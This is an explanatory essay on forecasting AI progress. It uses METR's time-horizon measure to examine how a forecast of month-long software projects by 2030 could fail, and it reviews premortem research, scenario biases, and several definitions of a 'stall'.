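# When an AI forecast fails: describing the future in which progress stalls, and where to draw its boundary

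## What it means to say how a forecast could be wrong

A forecast is a claim about the future with a date and a probability that expresses how confident the forecaster is. Forecasts about artificial intelligence mostly concern what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Many forecasters expect the fast improvement of recent years to continue. When asked what the world would look like if they were wrong, they usually describe progress stalling before AI systems reach some particular ability. That is only one of the ways such a forecast could fail.

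One example is the forecast "AI systems will complete month-long software projects by 2030", where "by 2030" means by the end of that year. It is based on a prediction from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) extended a trend and predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take humans a month. How the forecast could be wrong depends a good deal on what "month-long" means, so the measurement of task length comes first.

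### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which ranged from a second of human work to 30 hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of them against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the length of the task. (For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate.) Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers marked every run as a success or a failure. For each model they fitted a curve of this form:

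P(success) = σ( β · (log *h* − log *t*) )

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* and β are numbers fitted to the model's results, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero, and σ(0) is one half. So *h*, the model's time horizon, is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, read off the same curve, was four to six times shorter.

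The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult tasks are, not how long a model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page that carries its current figures, makes this point and notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, so a model with an eight-hour horizon does not usually work for eight hours. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not add up to a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do them side by side. The human times are for a newcomer to the project, such as a freelancer, and someone who already knew the code would need less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on a single task can be very different. On tasks near its horizon of a little over two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results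 on the rest.

The forecast extrapolates the growth of these horizons. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at the frontier (the most capable AI systems existing at a given date) had doubled about every seven months (207 days) since 2019, and the best model in their data had a horizon of 110 minutes. A month of full-time work is about 167 hours, which is 91 times as long, or six and a half doublings. At that rate, the doublings would take a little under four years, so counting from that model's release in April 2025, horizons would reach a month at the end of 2028. The model was above the trend line, which is presumably why the paper's central estimate is later, in mid-2029.

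### The worlds in which it fails

Suppose that 2030 ends and the forecast has failed. What happened?

The capability may arrive later than forecast. As of April 2025, a modest slowdown would have been enough to cause this. If the horizon had doubled every eleven months instead of every seven, it would have reached 167 hours in 2031. Kwa and colleagues themselves thought that limits on computing power could slow the trend. It may now take a larger slowdown. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that frontier models now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that second-hand figure is right, two doublings remain, and each would have to take about two years for the forecast to miss.

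The capability may also never come, because improvement in the most capable systems ends, or nearly ends, short of the month. This is what "stall" means here. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini (2025) listed several ways this could happen: developers run out of training data or computing power, funding dries up, or language models turn out to have a hard limit. On the last day of 2030, a stall and a delay would both appear as a missed deadline. They differ in what follows, so calling the miss a stall requires evidence beyond the miss itself.

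The capability could also take a form in which AI systems do most of the work in a month-long project, but people still choose the direction and fix the parts that go wrong. Consistent with this, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. METR found something similar when it asked models to design new AI evaluations. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A firm using such systems might finish a month-long project in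 a week with a handful of staff, but the forecast as written would still have failed, because the AI systems did not complete the project on their own.

People may also disagree about whether the capability arrived at all. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human work that lasts months involves other people. In a note on the measure's limits published by METR (2026), one of the time-horizon paper's main authors asked whether an AI with a three-year horizon would replace an employee who gets normal feedback from a manager, or do the whole job alone. The author wrote that "there is no right answer", because METR had no tasks with any back-and-forth with a human.

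A similar dispute is already under way over much shorter tasks. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons projected from benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) with data OpenAI and Google released about their internal AI use. At 80% success, he puts the real-world horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The benchmark-based estimates are 33 times longer for OpenAI, or nearly nine hours, and 41 times longer for Google.

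Some of that gap depends on whose working time is measured. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's own maintainers to fix the same issues, and METR bases its task lengths on people in the contractors' position. Naam allows for a factor of up to ten from this effect and thinks the gap is too big for it to explain. But at the top of Kwa and colleagues' range, less than a factor of two would be left to explain at OpenAI. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and Kwa and colleagues also found that models do worse on messier tasks of the same length. It is unclear how much each cause contributes. Meanwhile, informed people can disagree about whether today's systems can handle tasks that take a working day or only a quarter of an hour.

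### From "I could be wrong" to a failure scenario

"I could be wrong" applies to all of these worlds, so it doesn't tell the reader which one the forecaster has in mind. A forecaster who gives the example an 80% chance of being right already accepts a 20% chance that it is wrong. Nearly all of that 20% might be for progress that arrives late, or nearly all for progress that stalls. Two people who agree on the 80% can therefore disagree completely about the rest, in which case they would be surprised by different things and should prepare for different things.

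A scenario describes one way events could go. A failure scenario describes a world in which a given forecast turns out wrong, and it must commit to particular events. In an invented failure scenario for the example, the best time horizon reaches two working weeks in 2027, much larger training runs in 2028 add almost nothing, investors cut their spending in 2029, and at the end of 2030 the best systems still fail at most tasks longer than three weeks. Readers can compare this scenario with events as they happen, which they can't do with the statement "I could be wrong".

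A scenario without a probability isn't a forecast. *Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, sketches five futures, including "AI-Fizzle", in which AI progress stalls fairly soon. Aaronson and Barak wanted to make assumptions explicit and said they were not trying to assign probabilities, so nobody can mark them right or wrong, whatever happens. That is fine for an exercise of this kind, but it becomes a problem when somebody later cites a scenario as a prediction that came true.

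Carlini comes closer to a forecast. He wrote in March 2025 that he would not be surprised if language models outdid human experts at most economically useful cognitive work within three to five years, and that he would not be surprised by a plateau either. He called neither extreme likely. "Not surprised" could mean 5% or 30%, and the difference matters a lot to anyone who wants to check him in 2030. With a number attached, either of his two futures would be a forecast. (The number for a detailed stall scenario can never exceed the number for a stall of any sort, since every added detail is one more thing that has to come true.)

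Even a published probability range may leave out the scenarios in which the forecast fails. Kwa and colleagues gave an 80% interval, about two years wide, for when AI would reach the one-month horizon. They warned that it doesn't account for future changes in the trend or for doubts about whether the results carry over to real work, and that most of their uncertainty comes from these. The interval therefore estimates when AI will reach that horizon if the trend holds. Because a stall would break the trend, the 20% outside the interval is not an estimate of how likely a stall is.

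### Boundaries and resolution criteria

A boundary is a line stated in advance that separates the worlds in which a forecast holds from those in which it fails. A resolution criterion is the rule for finding out which side the world ended up on. It specifies which observation counts, by what date, and who judges. In the example, the boundary could be a 50% time horizon of 167 hours, and the criterion could be that METR publishes a figure at least that high for a publicly available model by 31 December 2030.

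Small choices in setting the boundary move the crossing date by months or years. If the boundary requires 80% success instead of 50%, the 50% horizon has to be four to six times longer, which delays the crossing by 14 to 18 months at one doubling every seven months. The estimates of how long tasks take humans also matter. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in those estimates included. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a systematic error as large as the ordinary spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about eight months of progress at the seven-month rate. The slope of the trend is therefore better established than any single point on it, but the boundary in the example is a single point.

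The way progress is measured also changes. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, it re-estimated 14 models, and the new values generally fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had, and its November update added much longer ones. The report on that update is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

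Equal multiples on the scale also may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A careful criterion therefore specifies the version of the task set and what to do if METR stops publishing.

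### The same demand on both sides

Someone who gives the example only a 20% chance has also made a forecast, an 80% chance that AI systems will not complete month-long software projects by the end of 2030. The boundary and the criterion are the same as for a forecaster who expects continued progress, but this sceptic's failure scenario is the capability arriving rather than progress stalling. "I could be wrong" is no more informative from a sceptic, who also needs to describe which systems would do the work, on what kind of project, and who would accept the result.

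Carlini argues that anyone who believes in a fundamental limit should commit now to a specific line that, if crossed, would make them say they were wrong. He held such a view himself around 2021, when he thought that training a model to predict the next piece of text could not yield coherent answers longer than a few paragraphs. He now says he was mistaken. He also says he would become much more sceptical of exponential growth if a year or two passed without a paper or product that showed how to train the next generation of models on the outputs of the current one.

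The deadline makes the two positions comparable. Without it, a single working system refutes "never", but no number of disappointing years refutes "eventually", which favors the optimist. With it, one rule settles both forecasts by the same day. The forecasters also need an agreed criterion for whether the capability has arrived. Otherwise, if it arrives in an unexpected form or people dispute its arrival, both can believe they were right.

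Two questions remain about the world in which AI progress stalls. Does describing it improve the forecaster's judgement, or only make the story more vivid? And can anyone draw its boundary so that events could fall on either side, and so that the optimist and the sceptic would have to agree on which side they fell?

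## Whether imagining failure improves a forecast

Imagining that a forecast has failed makes people less confident in it and helps them think of more reasons why it might fail. Several experiments have found one effect or the other. Hardly anyone has tested whether imagining failure also makes the forecast more accurate.

The exercise comes from project management, where the psychologist Gary Klein called it a premortem. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein (2007) explained that team members assume the project has already died and ask what did go wrong, rather than what might go wrong, as they would in an ordinary critique. *The premortem*, an online chapter reviewing the technique and the research behind it, lists the steps. The leader briefs the team on the plan and announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member then writes down, alone, every reason they can think of, including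 those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading these out, starting with the project manager, who later uses the list to strengthen the plan.

Part of a premortem's benefit comes from getting people to say what they already know. In one of Klein's cases, a team member who had been silent until the premortem revealed that military planning software wouldn't run efficiently on the laptops used in the field. A lone forecaster has no colleagues to hear from. Forecasters also usually have no plan to fix, so their premortem has to produce a probability instead of a better plan.

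### The procedure applied to one forecast

Take the example of month-long software projects by the end of 2030, with a published METR time horizon of at least 167 hours as the test. The forecaster gives it an 80% chance. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

1. **Assume the forecast has failed.** It is January 2031 and METR has published no such figure. The forecaster treats this as a fact to explain.
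2. **Write the history that led there.** One history is the stall sketched earlier, in which much larger training runs add almost nothing and investors then cut their spending. In another, horizons keep growing but only reach 120 hours by the deadline. The forecaster splits the 20% chance of failure into 6% for a stall and 14% for every other kind of miss.
3. **Extract early signs.** A useful sign has a date well before the deadline and is specific enough to check. "Investors lose patience" is too vague. "METR's highest published horizon is still below 80 hours at the end of 2028" will do, and so will "the largest AI developers spend less on computing in 2029 than in 2028".
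4. **Give each sign a probability under failure and under success.** It is easy to forget about success here. A disappointing flagship model might have a 90% chance of appearing in a world that stalls, which sounds ominous. If it also has an 80% chance of appearing in a world where the forecast succeeds, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1, and the disappointment should barely change anyone's mind.
5. **Revise when the signs arrive, or fail to.** The forecaster multiplies the starting probability of each world by the probability of the sign in that world, then divides by the total so that the results again add up to 100%.

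| | Forecast succeeds | Miss without a stall | Stall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting probability | 80% | 14% | 6% |
| Chance that the best horizon is below 80 hours at the end of 2028 | 15% | 60% | 90% |
| Revised probability if it is | 46.5% | 32.6% | 20.9% |
| Chance that spending then falls in 2029 | 20% | 30% | 70% |
| Revised probability if both happen | 27.6% | 29.0% | 43.4% |

For the first revision, the three products are 12%, 8.4% and 5.4%, which add up to 25.8%. Dividing 12 by 25.8 gives the 46.5% in the table. After one bad sign, the forecast is slightly more likely to fail than succeed, and after two, a stall is the most likely explanation. The spending figures already assume that the horizon has fallen short of expectations, because disappointing models are one reason for developers to spend less. A forecaster who treated the two signs as unrelated would count some of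 the same bad news twice.

Good news matters too. If the best horizon is above 80 hours at the end of 2028, the chance of failure drops from 20% to 8.4%. Weighting the two possible results by how likely they are gives back the number the forecaster started with:

25.8% × 53.5% + 74.2% × 8.4% ≈ 20%

Listing the signs shouldn't by itself change the forecast. Someone who raises the chance of failure from 20% to 35% without learning anything new about the world has probably just been swayed by the story. The one good reason to revise immediately is that writing the history turned up something the original estimate left out. For example, the forecaster might realise that METR could struggle to build enough month-long tasks to publish a figure at all. If the 20% didn't account for this, it was too low.

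A sceptic who gives the forecast only a 20% chance can use the same procedure, but has to assume the capability arrived and explain how. If the sceptic divides failure between the two kinds of miss in the same proportion and agrees with the other numbers in the table, a horizon above 80 hours at the end of 2028 should raise that 20% to 41%. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) includes a premortem prompt in which a language model has to explain how the consensus forecast turned out far too high, and then how it turned out far too low.

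### What the experiments measured

Advocates of the premortem often cite a figure of 30% from 1989 research by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington on prospective hindsight, which means treating a future event as if it has already happened. *The premortem* points out that people in this research generated about 30% more reasons when they imagined that an event had certainly happened. The researchers did not assess how good the reasons were, so the additional ones may have been good or bad. Klein was therefore mistaken when he wrote that the exercise improved people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

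*Back to the Future* separated two features of prospective hindsight, placing an event in the past and treating it as certain. Certainty strongly affected the explanations people gave, while placing the event in the past made little difference. This suggests that the important step for a forecaster is to assume the forecast failed, and that setting the story in 2031 adds little.

Rollier and Turner (1992), in *Creativity in Strategic Planning*, gave 64 professional planners two simulated business tasks, one with a scenario set in the future and one with a scenario written as if it had already happened. The planners produced more planning statements with the second kind, and raters scored the resulting plans higher overall. This doesn't conflict with the 1989 result, because a story told as history also sounds certain. The raters judged the quality of the plans, which goes a step beyond counting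 reasons, but nobody could check whether the plans would have worked.

Later experiments looked at confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) asked 178 university students to assess a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, under five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed lowered confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. When the students then proposed solutions, confidence also rose most in the premortem group. This rise makes sense for a plan, because people can repair it. But a forecaster who answers every imagined failure with a reason it won't happen could regain confidence without improving the forecast.

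Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, added a group that imagined success. They showed 53 students a university's plan to give everyone five days to change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined success or did an unrelated task as a control. The effect size was 0.81, or about four fifths of a standard deviation, which psychologists usually regard as large. The group that imagined success did not differ from the control group. In a second experiment, with 43 students, those who imagined failure alone lost about as much confidence as those who did so in groups, but an experiment this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

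*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less encouraging results from a much larger set of studies, with 2,345 participants across three preregistered studies and a pilot. Some participants predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results for money, which makes the studies unusually close to forecasting. The premortem again reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good outcome. But participants did not do more to improve their results, such as researching or updating a prediction. They also blamed their imagined failures more on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather.

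Forecasters could easily do the same, because it is more comfortable to imagine an AI forecast failing because of a recession or a war than because the forecaster misread the trend. A failure scenario that includes only outside shocks leaves the forecaster's own reasoning unexamined, so in at least one of the histories in step 2, the forecast should fail because the forecaster was wrong about how AI works.

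The best evidence that a premortem can find real problems comes from an experiment by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016), which *The premortem* also describes. They randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and gave every team 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to fit a new type of fuse to a torpedo. Some teams brainstormed and others did a premortem. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at finding problems that had surprised the original planners, which the panel could check because the plan was based on a historical case. The experiment tested whether people can identify the right dangers, but not whether they can estimate how probable each one is.

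### Considering the opposite

In related research, people argue against themselves without imagining any particular failure. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, ran two experiments with 150 participants. In one, people with firm views on the death penalty read about two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Such people tend to accept the study they like and criticize the other. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and told others to ask themselves at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had come out the other way. The second instruction reduced the bias more, both here and in the other experiment, where people chose questions to test a hunch about somebody's personality.

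Telling people to be unbiased probably fails because they already think they are. Lord and colleagues gave people a specific question to ask themselves instead, and forecasters can easily apply it to AI. If a new model beats expectations, an optimist can ask how much weight they would have given the same benchmark had the model done badly, and a sceptic can ask the reverse when a model disappoints.

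The technique also helps experts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer studied anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. When they had experts in a real-world setting list arguments against the number, it influenced their estimates less. An AI forecaster who has just read a famous prediction for 2027 has such an anchor, and could list reasons why 2027 is wrong before choosing a year.

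All of these experiments measured bias. The researchers compared groups and showed that people were less attached to their starting point, but they did not collect forecasts and check them against what happened.

### Confidence and accuracy

Losing confidence only helps someone who had too much of it. The Brier score makes this precise. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. If events of a certain kind happen with frequency *p* and a forecaster always gives them probability *q*, the average score is:

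*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

Forecasters can't reduce the first term, which reflects how unpredictable the events are. The second term is the penalty for being miscalibrated. For example, a premortem might lower a forecaster's probability from 80% to 65%. If the events happen 60% of the time, the average score improves from 0.28 to 0.24. If they happen 80% of the time, it gets worse, from 0.16 to 0.18. We can't tell whether the forecasts improved from an experiment that only records the fall from 80% to 65%.

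A few studies have measured accuracy directly. In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition* (2024), participants gave a probability, worked through tasks that broke the question into parts, and could then revise their answer. Most (69%) kept their original answer, and the Brier scores of those who revised improved by about 0.05 on average. That gain is meaningful, but the exercise was not a premortem, and the result covers only people who saw a reason to revise. Because the comparison is between their earlier and later answers, some of the improvement might have come from thinking about the question again.

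The most direct test of a premortem's effect on accuracy used language models instead of people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) compared many prompts with a plain control. A prompt combining scenario analysis with a premortem reduced the models' error score by 0.004, a difference well within chance (p = 0.48). The true effect probably lies between a reduction of about 0.016 and an increase of about 0.008, so a large benefit is unlikely. A prompt built on conditional odds ratios, written by a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional forecasting record), raised the error score by 0.016, though this could also be chance given the number of prompts tested. It is unclear how far these results apply to people, who have different biases and might benefit more from an instruction to stop and think.

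Emergency physicians have taken an interest in considering the opposite, which could help them think of the right disease. In medicine, too, the benefit is uncertain. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, published in 2020, found limited evidence that the strategy improves clinical reasoning and called for research on whether it improves diagnoses.

### Why a detailed story is convincing

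Writing failure scenarios could also make forecasts worse, because people often judge a story to be more probable when it has more detail. Added detail can never make a story more probable (P(A and B) ≤ P(A)). Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even professional forecasters can judge a scenario more probable when it includes more detail. In 1982 they asked 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts, about events in the following year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) reports geometric mean estimates of 0.14%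 for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, even though its scenario could happen only if the suspension did.

An invasion of Poland gives the two governments a reason to break off relations. Without it, readers have to think of a reason themselves, and many don't. Schul, Mayo and colleagues (2007) describe such judgements as depending on how good the story is, so a chain of causally linked events can seem more likely than a few of those events alone. But a story that gives one reason leaves out others, such as a spy scandal or a crisis in the Middle East, that could also have led to a break in relations.

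The stall history from step 2 has the same structure. Suppose there is a 50% chance that horizons reach two working weeks in 2027, a 10% chance that the larger training runs of 2028 then add almost nothing, a 60% chance that investors respond by cutting their spending in 2029, and an 80% chance that the best systems then still fail at most tasks longer than three weeks at the deadline. The whole story has a probability of 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 2.4%. The last two steps seem likely once the training runs have disappointed, so a reader can forget that the disappointment had only a 10% chance of happening.

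Explaining an outcome also makes it seem more likely, even if the explanation is invented. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, reviewed the evidence for this "explanation bias". In the first demonstration, participants read the case histories of psychiatric patients and explained why a patient might later have done something specific, such as joining the Peace Corps or committing suicide. They knew the event was hypothetical but still rated it as more likely afterwards. Other researchers found the bias in judgements about elections and sports, and in one experiment the effect lasted at least a week.

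This is a problem for the usual interpretation of the premortem experiments. If explaining any outcome makes it seem more likely, then explaining a failure should lower confidence whether or not the person was already overconfident. The drop in confidence that Veinott and her colleagues observed could therefore be a correction or a new bias toward pessimism. The results from Keysor and colleagues are a little evidence against a new bias, because imagining success didn't make their students significantly more confident than the control group. But the study had only 53 students, split into three groups.

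Hirt and Markman also tested a remedy in three experiments, asking some participants to explain one hypothetical outcome and others to explain two. Explaining a second outcome reduced the bias, even when it wasn't the opposite of the first. People who had explained one alternative went on to think of others without prompting. The remedy worked well only when the alternative seemed plausible. For AI forecasts, this suggests that a forecaster who has written a stall scenario should also write one in which the capability arrives late and one in which it arrives on time, all with equal care. A token stall scenario that the forecaster finds absurd probably won't help.

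### When the probabilities add up to more than one

A risk of writing several scenarios is that people may give too much probability to all of them. Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this in *Support Theory* (1994) by arguing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that a description gains probability when someone unpacks it by listing the specific possibilities it contains. When they asked Stanford undergraduates how likely it was that a death was due to natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked separately about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes, the average answers were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

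A forecaster who gives a stall a 6% chance might, when asked about separate causes, give 4% to a shortage of training data, 4% to a shortage of computing power, 5% to a collapse in funding and 3% to a hard limit in the technology. These add up to 16%. Double counting could explain some of the difference, since a data shortage might cause funding to collapse, and the sum would then include the same future twice. Asking how likely each cause is to be the main one removes the overlap. If the total is still 16%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. The 6% could be too low, because the forecaster may have forgotten about funding when giving it.

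Philip Tetlock found the same pattern in experts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he had specialists work through detailed scenarios for places such as Canada, where Quebec might or might not secede. The more the experts broke possible futures into specific scenarios, the more probability they gave them, until the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than one. The exercises didn't make their forecasts more accurate. They most affected the people Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were otherwise his better forecasters. Hedgehogs, who see the world through one big idea, were less affected. Foxes seem to be good at imagining how things could turn out differently, which is normally an advantage but becomes a disadvantage when they are asked to do it repeatedly.

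A vivid stall scenario might make 20% feel reasonable to a forecaster who had given a stall 6%. The obvious fix is to require the probabilities of all outcomes to add up to one. The outcomes can't overlap, and they have to cover every possibility, including a category for anything the forecaster hasn't thought of. The forecaster then has to decide whether the extra 14 points come from success or from a late arrival, and why. Often there is no good answer, so the forecaster lowers the 20%.

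If the probabilities add up to more than 100% after a forecaster imagines failure, mechanically rescaling them is less useful than returning to the earlier numbers and changing only those for which the exercise turned up a reason. For example, a forecaster who starts with a 20% chance of failure might write two failure scenarios and then give 75% to success, 30% to a late arrival and 20% to a stall, a total of 125%. Dividing each by 1.25 gives 60%, 24% and 16%, so the chance of failure has doubled to 40% because of two stories. The rescaled probabilities are consistent because they add up to 100%, but they can still be badly wrong.

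### Carlini's two futures

In his essay, Carlini uses these ideas as a practitioner, outside an experiment. He tells one story in which progress is rapid and another in which it plateaus.

The case for rapid progress is that some technologies help build their successors. Better computers gave engineers better tools for designing computers, and a machine tool accurate to a centimetre can help make a more accurate one. Carlini thinks language models may have started to work this way. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek made its r1 model by having an earlier model attempt hard problems, then training it to do more of what had led to correct answers.

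Carlini's example of a plateau is the American space programme. When NASA began in 1958, it received 0.1% of the federal budget. Its funding grew tenfold in three years and another fourfold in the next four, and by the end of the 1960s it had put people on the moon. Within a few years its share of the budget had halved and never recovered, even though an intelligent observer might have expected a lunar base to follow the landings. Carlini sees a parallel in AI, where much of the progress has come from spending more on each training run, and where investors could stop paying if they tired of the hype.

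The NASA story is persuasive because it is concrete, its causes fit together, and it really happened, though to a different technology. Readers should be careful with it for the same reasons. It shows that a fast-growing programme can stop when its funding ends, but not how often this happens. To find out, a forecaster would need to look at many technologies that grew on large budgets.

Carlini also gives early signs of a plateau, as step 3 requires. He would expect more models like OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which he thought only slightly better than GPT-4, and he would expect further training to add little to them. He comes close to step 4 when he discusses funding. He expected the next investment rounds at the leading developers to reach tens or hundreds of billions of dollars whether or not models kept improving greatly. If he is right, a round of that size is about equally likely in either future,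 so its likelihood ratio is near one and it is very weak evidence for either. He doubted that funding would rise from hundreds of billions into the trillions unless AI was producing clear benefits, so a round in the trillions would be real evidence against his plateau.

Carlini gives neither future a probability, but he does give one for a narrower question. He offered to write a paper with any sceptic who could propose a set of problems that are trivial for humans and that no model would solve in the near future. He put the chance that models would solve the proposed problems within a year or two at about 70%, a forecast that can be tested once the problems are written down.

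Carlini says he wants to persuade readers to have wide margins of error, which is a goal about confidence. Whether their forecasts also become more accurate depends on how much probability they give to outcomes between his two futures. Carlini expects the outcome to fall somewhere in that range, but he covers it in one bracketed sentence after giving each extreme its own story. If Tversky and Koehler are right about unpacking, a reader could easily finish the essay giving too much probability to both extremes and too little to the outcome Carlini thinks most likely. The simplest correction would be to add a third story, in which AI improves steadily but more slowly. That story would have to differ from his plateau, in which models still get cheaper and somewhat more capable, and the boundary between the two isn't obvious.

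## What counts as a stall

"Stall" can mean at least five things, so a forecast of a stall can be right under one meaning and wrong under another. For example, Carlini's plateau isn't a stall on a strict reading, because the models in it still improve a little. So far in this report, the word has meant a lasting end, or near end, to improvement. People also use it when progress slows, when AI improves without changing much outside the industry, and when somebody shuts the research down.

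### Five meanings and how to test for them

The tests below measure capability by METR's 50% time horizon. Their thresholds are arbitrary, and a forecaster could defend different ones, but has to choose before the results come in.

The strictest kind of stall is a flatline, in which the best system at the end of a period is no more capable than the best one at its start, apart from measurement error. One possible test is whether the best published horizon rises by less than 25% over two years. With a much shorter window, an ordinary gap between releases would count as a flatline.

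In a slowdown, capability keeps rising, but more slowly. The forecaster has to choose an earlier rate for comparison and specify how far below it growth must fall to count as slow. At the seven-month doubling time of 2019–2025, the horizon doubles 3.4 times in two years, so one test for a slowdown is whether it doubles fewer than half as many times (1.7) over the same period. The scale matters too, because a horizon that gains the same number of hours each year takes longer and longer to double.

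A shortfall means that AI capability levels off below a named level, such as completing month-long software projects. An outcome counts as a shortfall rather than a delay if, on the deadline, the best horizon is below that level and would need more than five further years to reach it at the pace of the previous two years.

AI can also keep improving but change society little, which we can call weak impact. Capability measures can't detect it, so the test needs a figure from the wider economy, such as output per hour worked in the United States growing by less than 2% a year while horizons keep doubling. This test is crude because productivity depends on many things besides AI, and firms may take years to reorganise around a new tool.

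An imposed stop happens when somebody who could permit or pay for further progress decides not to. Governments can pass laws, companies can shelve models and investors can withdraw their money. A stop counts as imposed if a dated decision comes before the halt or slowdown, the decision holds for at least a year, and the work it ended was still producing gains.

That last condition is hard to check when the money runs out. If investors leave because the latest models disappointed them, the lack of money is partly a result of slow technical progress. A forecaster could look at the last few training runs before the cuts. Money was the limit if each extra dollar was still buying about as much improvement as before, but technical progress was already slowing if it was buying much less.

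The meanings overlap, because an imposed stop is a possible cause of a flatline, a slowdown or a shortfall. Someone who predicts only "a stall" has not said what happens to capability or why.

### The same numbers under each meaning

Suppose the best published horizon grows by 30 hours a year from the end of 2026. (These figures are invented.)

| End of year | Best horizon | Doublings in the past year |
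| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 40 hours | |
| 2027 | 70 hours | 0.81 |
| 2028 | 100 hours | 0.51 |
| 2029 | 130 hours | 0.38 |
| 2030 | 160 hours | 0.30 |

At the end of 2030, the tests give these results:

| Meaning | Is it a stall? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flatline | No | The horizon rose 60% in two years |
| Slowdown, compared with 2019–2025 | Yes | 0.68 doublings in two years, and the limit is 1.7 |
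| Slowdown, compared with 2026–2028 | No, narrowly | 0.68 doublings in two years, and the limit is 0.66 |
| Shortfall before month-long projects (167 hours) | No | The horizon would get there around March 2031 |
| Shortfall before year-long projects (2,000 hours) | Yes | It would take another 61 years at 30 hours a year |
| Weak impact | Unknown | Depends on the economy |
| Imposed stop | Unknown | Depends on why growth slowed |

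The forecast of month-long projects by the end of 2030 fails in this world, because 160 hours is less than 167. A sceptic who bet against it because they expected AI to stall first would win the bet, but would be wrong about the stall.

An optimist could accurately plot the hours as a straight line going up, and a sceptic could just as accurately plot the doublings as declining every year. Unless they had agreed on a scale and a baseline in 2026, both could say that events had confirmed what they said about a stall. The result for year-long projects depends less on the scale. If the horizon instead kept doubling at the average rate of 2029 and 2030, it would still need about 11 years to reach 2,000 hours.

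### AI-Fizzle

In AI-Fizzle, one of the five worlds Aaronson and Barak published in April 2023, AI "runs out of steam" fairly soon. It still matters more than cryptocurrency did, takes over some human jobs and raises productivity, but it is a disappointment "relative to current expectations".

The word "current" is ambiguous. In April 2023 it referred to what people expected a few weeks after the release of GPT-4, but someone reading the essay today will take it to mean what people expect now. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites METR figures in which the horizon of the best models grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If progress had ended for good at 12 hours, a reader from 2023 might well have been impressed by such systems, but investors who had just paid for the data centres of 2026 would have been badly disappointed.

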